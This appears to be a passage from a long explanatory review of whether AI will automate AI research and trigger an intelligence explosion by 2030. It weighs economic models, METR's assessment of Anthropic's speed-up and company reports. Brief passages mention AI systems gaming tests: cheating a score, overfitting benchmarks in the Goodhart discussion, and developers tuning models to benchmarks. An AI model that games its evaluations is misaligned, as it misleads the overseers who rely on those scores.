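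The dates around 2027 and 2028 come partly from extending recent trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on its own research and projected that its Claude models would lead that research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons instead. If these keep doubling about every three months, they grow 16-fold a year, and AI should be able to complete research projects that take people several months by mid-2028. Both projections assume that rapid growth seen over a short period will continue. For Todd's to hold, the share of work that Claude leads has to climb from about a quarter to nearly all of it, and the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

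### What company leaders say

Leaders of the main AI companies gave similar dates before the 2026 results. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought at about that time that AGI was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" in two to three years, or by early 2028 at the latest.

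In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-authored a forecast with Chan and colleagues. They write that AI is "on track" to take over most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI research in the next few years, and that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously".

The 2026 forecast is narrower than those of 2025, since AI could automate AI research without matching people at everything else. It also does not predict an explosion. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so their expectations are evidence about the next year or two. But their companies also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Patel and Kokotajlo agree with the leaders, but not fully independently, since both rely heavily on what the companies publish.

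### From checkable results to research judgment

The most doubtful step in this case is the assumption that AI systems able to solve well-defined problems will also become able to choose which problems to work on. A good AI researcher knows which questions are worth asking, which experiments would answer them, and when an odd result deserves a second look. Reinforcement learning works best when success can be checked quickly, and there is no quick way to check whether a research direction was a good choice.

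Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks many researchers at AI companies mistake skill at engineering for skill at research. They expect AI to outdo them within a few years because they see how fast it is improving at engineering. Lambert agrees that models will soon be superhuman at the difficult job of running software across many chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". As execution gets easier, good ideas become the scarce resource. On this view, progress would be rapid, but people would still set its direction.

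Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, thinks the difficulty lies in measurement. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI cannot raise by cheating. Wu thinks defining such a score is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replies that AI research already has good ways to score progress. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and researchers can measure exactly how well it does this on text it has not seen. Other tests would work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or whether, and how fast, a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A method that improves one ability also tends to improve others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also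 proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use them in many fields.

He also argues that better training data doesn't depend on experts from every field. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Specialists in machine learning do that work, so an AI with their skills could do it too.

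These replies establish that AI research has definite measures of success, but applying them can be slow and expensive. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes. To find out whether a new design helps a model rediscover relativity, researchers would have to train a large model on old texts, perhaps for months, and repeat this for each new design. In mathematics, a search can go through millions of failed attempts, but in AI research it can go through many only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Some conceptual advances take far longer to judge. In Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, they discuss breakthroughs whose value took as long as a century to confirm.

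A second reply is that AI can learn research judgment too. Chan and colleagues cite results in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. One group of systems found better solutions to an AI safety problem than people did. Another system carried out a project from idea to written paper, and the paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Part of research judgment can also be checked, because every experiment an AI company runs produces a record of whether an idea worked. The company can train a model on those records to predict which ideas will work. But picking the best of several proposed ideas is easier than thinking of a new one, and Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced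 researchers can complete.

The forecast for 2030 could still hold even if human judgment remained necessary for a while. Suppose people still had to choose research directions, which made up 10% of the work in a project, and AI made everything else almost instantaneous. Projects would then go about ten times as fast, and the six years of progress that Patel wants to fit into one would take just over seven months. The pace could not rise further until AI took over some of the remaining 10%, so this would be a single large jump instead of a runaway. The jump would also require AI to make experiments almost instantaneous, and experiments need chips and time however many researchers are available.

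## The case that AI will improve itself without running away

Most skeptics of runaway self-improvement accept that AI already speeds up AI research. They argue that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and that better AI does not help enough to make up for the added difficulty. Progress would then continue, perhaps very quickly, but only as long as companies kept adding chips, money and people.

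### How strong the loop is now

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

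Naam takes his model of the loop from Cunningham and colleagues. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. To test for this with real data, they multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research effort, r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable
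- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which amounts to the same test as a growth exponent p above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough figures into the model. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their estimate, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. At that rate, ten points of progress make research 2.4 times as productive, less than the fourfold increase needed to keep up the pace.

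This leaves a gap of a factor of 1.7, much smaller than Naam's 5 to 10. On the same scale, Naam's claim would mean each point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. Both use the same model, so they probably disagree because their data differ. Cunningham and colleagues derive their 9% from reports of how much AI helps engineers, but faster engineering does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Naam relies on data from OpenAI, which he thinks show the loop is weak.

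In his November follow-up, Naam compares such data with forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI, about 12 minutes. Part of the gap exists because the two figures describe different models, and Naam's ratio falls to 33 for comparable models. He also responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for research, where an agent that usually fails can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot.

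None of these figures is precise. Whitfill and Cunningham, who wrote the original paper with seven others, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The gap is also changing, because the research gain from each point of capability has recently been rising. If that continues, a gap of 1.7 could close soon, but a gap of 10 would close only if AI came to do a much larger part of the research.

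### Why ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until their general intelligence caused a break in human history. He says such growth would be so unusual that nobody should expect it without strong evidence. He also sees reasons to expect that it won't happen. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, a single slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process, and physical resources are limited. AI systems have also become more intelligent much more slowly than their hardware has improved.

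Thorstad finds the evidence for runaway self-improvement weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, argued that a roughly constant design effort had historically doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If that were true, more intelligent designers could double it sooner, and each doubling would then make the next one faster. Thorstad replies that the design effort grew over that period, and that this growth sustained the doublings.

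The history of computer chips supports him on this point. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Chan and colleagues cite, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it. The number doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. A workforce of the original size would therefore have needed about 36 years for the last doubling.

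On the same figures, the fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out a runaway. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 22 times, while effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If every improvement in chips had enlarged the workforce of chip designers in proportion, progress would have accelerated steeply.

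Engineers use computers to design better chips, which make better computers, but this feedback loop did not cause runaway progress. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that such loops have always reached some limit, and that AI may or may not be the first exception. The returns to research on chips were high, but the loop was weak because design software did only part of the work. People still had to do the rest, and companies had to build factories. The essay applies the same reasoning to early coding assistants. If a shortage of junior programmers had been holding back AI, companies would have hired more of them, so a tool that did junior programming could not have made much difference. That argument is weaker now that AI agents do far more than junior programming.

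Chips are also an unusually favorable case. For the US economy as a whole, the figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply an r of only about 0.3. They measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. As Chan and colleagues note, extra labor alone achieves less than extra labor with extra equipment, so an r that counts only labor is lower. Ideas have become harder to find in nearly every field economists have examined, but how much harder varies too widely for chips and farming to settle the question for AI.

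Thorstad's point about the slow growth of intelligence depends partly on the choice of scale, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, makes a related argument that partly avoids this problem because it is based on what people gained from better computers. Computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but its effect on society has been gradual because extra computing brings sharply diminishing benefits. If an AI system's skill at designing its successor rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, progress is barely faster than linear.

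Whether AI research has such sharply diminishing returns is an empirical question. Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than a forecast for 2030 needs. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an intelligence explosion only has to compress years of progress into months. It could do that and then fade long before AI became as powerful as the hypothesis Thorstad criticizes requires.

### How far the estimates of r can be trusted

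Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI. In each subfield, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of researchers with gains in training efficiency, meaning the same performance for less training compute. They counted anyone who had published a paper in the subfield as a researcher. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21.

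Chan and colleagues infer from these estimates that the pace would be tenfold about 1.5 years after full automation. To reach that pace, the efficiency of algorithms would have to double about 8.5 times, a gain of roughly 360-fold, with no other bottleneck and no fall in r. The 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 came while companies were adding researchers and chips.

The main reason to suspect that the estimates are too high is that computing power grew along with research labor, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to labor may have come from chips. The average r across the three subfields is about 1.4. If chips accounted for more than 28% of the measured progress, the true value is below 1.

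Some methods also deliver their full benefit only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and co-authors in which the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, where it took more than twice as long to double. The small-scale rate may be too pessimistic for a software-only explosion, because companies would already have today's large stock of chips. But they could no longer count on next year's larger runs to make new methods worthwhile.

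Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for agents. They also ignore the possibility that AI researchers become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so more capable AI could add more to research than a head count suggests.

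Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that allow a rough check on r by a different method. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If chips make up two-thirds of research costs, research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, Gundlach's figure for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for all stages. The two estimates that cover all stages, 3.5-fold and tenfold, give r values of 1.1 and 2.1. Gundlach's estimate of 2.5-fold for the first stage of the largest training runs gives 0.8, which is below the threshold.

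Naam's conclusion can hold even if r is above 1, as most of these estimates suggest, because he is measuring something different from Chan and colleagues. The value of r shows how much progress extra research effort produces. Naam is asking how strong the whole loop is, which also depends on how much research effort better AI adds. Chan and colleagues assume full automation, so algorithms that are 1% more efficient provide 1% more AI researchers. The other two numbers in the test then multiply to 1, and only r matters. Today people still do much of the work, so better algorithms add much less to research.

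A weak loop in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out an explosion later. If r is 1.5 and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency now adds only about 0.07% to 0.13% to research effort. Full automation would raise that to 1%, or 7.5 to 15 times as much, which is more than enough to close Naam's gap. But Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, because he thinks that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace as research gets harder.

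Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, questions whether large numbers of agents doing AI research in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Lambert takes a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he thinks that the more agents a company puts on a problem, the more they will repeat each other's work. He also expects a "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for progress slowing as a field's problems grow more intricate. Lambert thinks people will look back and find that progress was closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

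Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, which implies gains instead of these losses. A value that high is hard to believe for a workforce of millions, and it is another sign that some of the gains attributed to labor in the historical data came from chips.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running AI systems. If millions of AI researchers had to share today's chips for their experiments, most of them might have nothing useful to do. But better judgment could help by letting them run fewer, more informative experiments.

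Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, each of limited use without the other, if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labor L in a standard formula:

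research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of computing relative to labor. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows when labor increases and computing stays fixed, if the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 1,000,000 times the labor |
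|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers achieve only twice as much, because they are limited by how many experiments they can run. For any value below 1, extra labor eventually stops helping. A software-only explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improved that a fixed team of humans could also produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

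At σ = 1, adding labor keeps helping, but only in proportion to labor's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor's weight is also a third, r for people and chips together has to be above 3 for self-improvement to run away, which is well above the estimates.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power each company used, then examined how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

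They analyzed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted research compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest training runs a company could run, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

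A simplified example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by using 100 times as much computing per researcher. Its use of computing has risen much more than the price has fallen, so computing appears to be a good substitute for labor, with a σ of 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also become 100 times as big. A full-scale experiment then takes 100 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Yet the company still runs as many experiments per researcher, so it has apparently been unable to replace them with labor, and σ is 0.

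More efficient algorithms do not relax the limit in the second analysis. They let a company get more out of its experiments, but they also raise the level of the largest model it can train, and its experiments have to match that level. Buying more chips does not help either if the largest training run grows as fast as the company's supply of chips.

Whitfill and Wu do not know which analysis is right, and both depend on a rough assumption. They took the ratio of research computing to training computing from a single report, which put it at one third for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Another estimate for OpenAI that year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put experiments at 90% of research and development computing and final training runs at 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could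 be wrong. The full-scale analysis is more vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance.

The data also come from a period when computing became abundant relative to labor. Automation would reverse this by giving companies many more researchers per chip, so an elasticity estimated from that period may not apply. The study therefore identifies a condition that could prevent an explosion but does not establish whether it holds.

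The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers may not need full-scale experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale gives the same information, a company can run a thousand times as many. By itself, this greatly increases the number of experiments once, and then the number is fixed again. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller experiments, or make discoveries that need none. Small experiments can also miss important discoveries, as the transformer shows.

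### Tasks that resist automation

Even with enough computing power, AI will probably be much better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could lead to a growth spurt that looks like the start of an explosion and then ends. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the computing needed to build the model falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency roughly doubles. Further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50.

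The process that AI improves can also reach a limit. If the programs that run a chip's basic operations already achieve 50% of the speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double their speed. AI may improve these programs first because automatic checks on them are quick. New neural network designs take longer to evaluate but have more room for improvement.

Results on recent tests are similarly uneven. For *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) had 13 leading models attempt 45 AI research tasks written by about 60 researchers. Each task comes with a working solution, and the score is how much of the gap between that solution and a perfect result the model closes on a hidden test. For example, a model that raises the share of problems solved from 11% to 74% has closed 71% of the gap. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable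 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks from the first stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But their scores measure distance from perfection, and human experts may also be far from perfect on some tasks. A company can also benefit from an improvement that closes only a small part of that gap. The weak results in the first stage of training are stronger evidence for their conclusion, because better methods there would improve every model a company builds.

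The usual reply is that tasks that are hard to automate today may not stay hard for long. If people still do half the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most twice as fast. Each time AI takes over half of the remaining work, that limit doubles, so progress can keep accelerating as long as automation advances fast enough. The model by Davidson and co-authors that Chan and colleagues cite supports this in principle, for software and hardware research together. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

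An acceleration could also stay confined to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy but don't feed back into AI research. If further efficiency gains improve broad capabilities less and less, perhaps because those require data that can only come from the outside world, AI could become far better at AI research while improving much more slowly at most other work.

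In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also rejects the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. An AI that improves itself against a set of tests may become very good at those tests without becoming equally good at what they were meant to measure. Patel and Kokotajlo would answer that automated researchers could work out how to train the missing skills, just as they expect these researchers to work out how to train AI to learn on the job. That answer is more convincing where the obstacle is a poor training method than where the only useful data come from slow experiments, as in much of biology.

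### Long training runs and scarce data

Long training runs limit how often AI can produce an improved successor. The finite-time singularity that Ord analyzed would be impossible unless these runs could keep getting shorter. Long runs are less of an obstacle to a large but finite jump. Companies could fit about twelve three-month rounds of improvement between December 2026 and the end of 2029. If each round doubled efficiency, the total gain would be about 4,000-fold.

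Besides improving a model after its initial training, companies could shorten the rounds by training more efficiently. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would cut a 90-day run to nine days, but only for a model of the same ability. A better model would use some of the saving for more training, so a company must choose between faster rounds and larger gains in ability. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back an intelligence explosion.

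A shortage of training data could also slow self-improvement, because once AI is better than people at research, human examples are no longer good enough to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that each step would take longer but argues that each would still be shorter than the last, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if successive steps would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the lack of human data makes each one 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to about 32, which could push a forecast past 2030.

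The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same at every stage. If the data for each new generation of AI were twice as hard to produce as for the last, all three steps would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. The handicap may stay small in mathematics and programming, where AI can generate new problems and check its own answers, but it could grow in fields where each generation needs more evidence from the physical world.

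If the software loop fades, AI could still accelerate its own progress by improving chips and the factories that make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these hardware loops would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. New factories and chip-making machines take years to build, so this route supports predictions of an eventual explosion more than predictions of one by 2030.

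## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached that estimate in November 2026 after studying the company from the inside for eleven weeks. Other estimates, drawn from company statements, staff surveys and public records, range from no detectable change to a twelvefold gain. Much of this spread arises because the sources measure different things, including the speed of coding, research and model improvement. Faster coding is only one contributor to faster research, which is in turn only one contributor to faster model improvement.

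### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic from within between August 12 and October 29, 2026, working the equivalent of two or three full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. The scores covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

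The published part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The uncertainty is larger than that interval, which accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

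METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part at first, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace about 1.8-fold. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

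AI was still mostly helping people do research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that it could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

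Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

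The difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company crosses the threshold when progress reaches that rate and AI plausibly explains the increase. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of that document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

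### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to estimate that they now work about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

The first step separates software from chips. Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency (software) and training compute (chips), and AI has sped up only the software part. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, software progress has to triple for total growth to double, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If software supplied two-thirds, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets a similar range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's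 share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labor when computing power stays the same. Doubling or tripling software progress then requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the speed-up may need to be about tenfold.

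A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth more than ten times as many staff, because it is as if each researcher could think, read, type and talk for ten days each calendar day, while a team ten times as large would spend much of its time coordinating. Anthropic staff estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times in October, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But they answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

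The calculation magnifies any error in the original measurement. The table applies the first two steps to other values in METR's range, assuming that software accounted for half of the earlier growth and that AI caused the entire acceleration.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
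| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, would imply that researchers are about three times as fast, rather than nine. The conversion is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling overall progress would require a speed-up of about 5 times, or about 8 times under the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

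### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that AI will speed up researchers more as it improves, so better models would arrive sooner and speed up research further. Extrapolating this compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but thinks METR's findings point to much earlier dates than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*.

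Patel expects automated research to compress the six years of progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one, which would require more than a steady doubling of pace. If Anthropic's pace stayed at double, the next year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled again every three months, running at 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the old rate, the year would bring 7.5 years of progress, more than Patel expects. But Anthropic's first doubling took about a year, so each later one would have to happen four times as quickly.

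A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this. Under Cotra's assumptions, if chip growth continued at its earlier rate, reaching 16 times the old pace would require software to progress 31 times as fast. Researchers would then have to work almost 1,000 times as fast. They would need a smaller speedup if companies gave experiments much more computing power. But if extra labor were a poor substitute for experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two analyses suggests, no speedup of researchers would be enough.

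The extrapolation also assumes that AI will take over the parts of research that people still do. If AI cannot speed up 5% of a researcher's work, that researcher can never become more than 20 times as fast. If each training run still takes three months, there is time for only about four generations of models, one after another, in the year. If returns to research effort are at the low end of the estimates, the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's help does.

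Even if the pace kept doubling, the outcome might not be superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at everything. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a computer or another model can grade the result. Superintelligence would require the same gains to extend to work with no clear test of success.

### Why code and self-reports give higher figures

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), reporting on the company's securities filing, puts code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level.

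METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase meant for research. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then Kwa (2026) calculates

speed-up of researchers = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, but the estimated overall speed-up hardly changes at lower or higher values. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time away from it, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. If coding is a very good substitute, researchers spend almost all their time on it, and a fourfold gain in speed is enough. The overall speed-up is between 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

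A line of code may also be worth less than before. In a METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as an interactive diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but notes that others at METR disagree.

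Applying the same formula to the third-quarter figure gives a speed-up of 6.7, much closer to Cotra's ten. But the formula becomes less reliable as the amount of code grows, because AI-written code can get longer without doing more when researchers no longer have time to read it.

People also misjudge their own speed. In 2025 METR randomly assigned experienced software developers to do tasks with or without AI. Those using AI were 19% slower but believed they had been about 20% faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR could not complete a follow-up, partly because developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Their unwillingness suggests the tools have become much more useful, but it also ruled out the best way to measure the improvement.

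People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work instead of their speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of the work. The two can differ because someone who quickly finishes many minor tasks may add little to the project. Survey design also matters. METR (2026) examined a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its AI could not yet automate research, and found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

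Anthropic's newer measure, the share of research and development work that Claude leads, doesn't rely on counting lines of code. The company reported a share of 26% for August 2026, based on ratings from its own models. The measure doesn't show how much sooner the company finishes a better model. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but people or chips still slow the rest, the overall gain could be small.

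### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, from which Naam derived the 12-minute time horizon, suggest a weaker effect than Anthropic's figures do. OpenAI has also reported that its GPT-5.6 model launched and monitored a training process that made generating text over 15% more efficient.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes that example and one from Google DeepMind, which shows that a large improvement to one component can produce a much smaller improvement in the whole system. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, sped up an important operation in training the company's Gemini models by 23%. Total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up only about 5% of it.

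Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

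A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His account gives a different impression from the October report, but both may be true. AI could have begun to matter more after October, or it could have helped all along while research grew harder, so that progress stayed steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace because it rests on a measured trend. Google DeepMind's steady index and METR's lower figure for all developers suggest that Anthropic's doubling does not describe the whole industry.

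### Discoveries outside the companies

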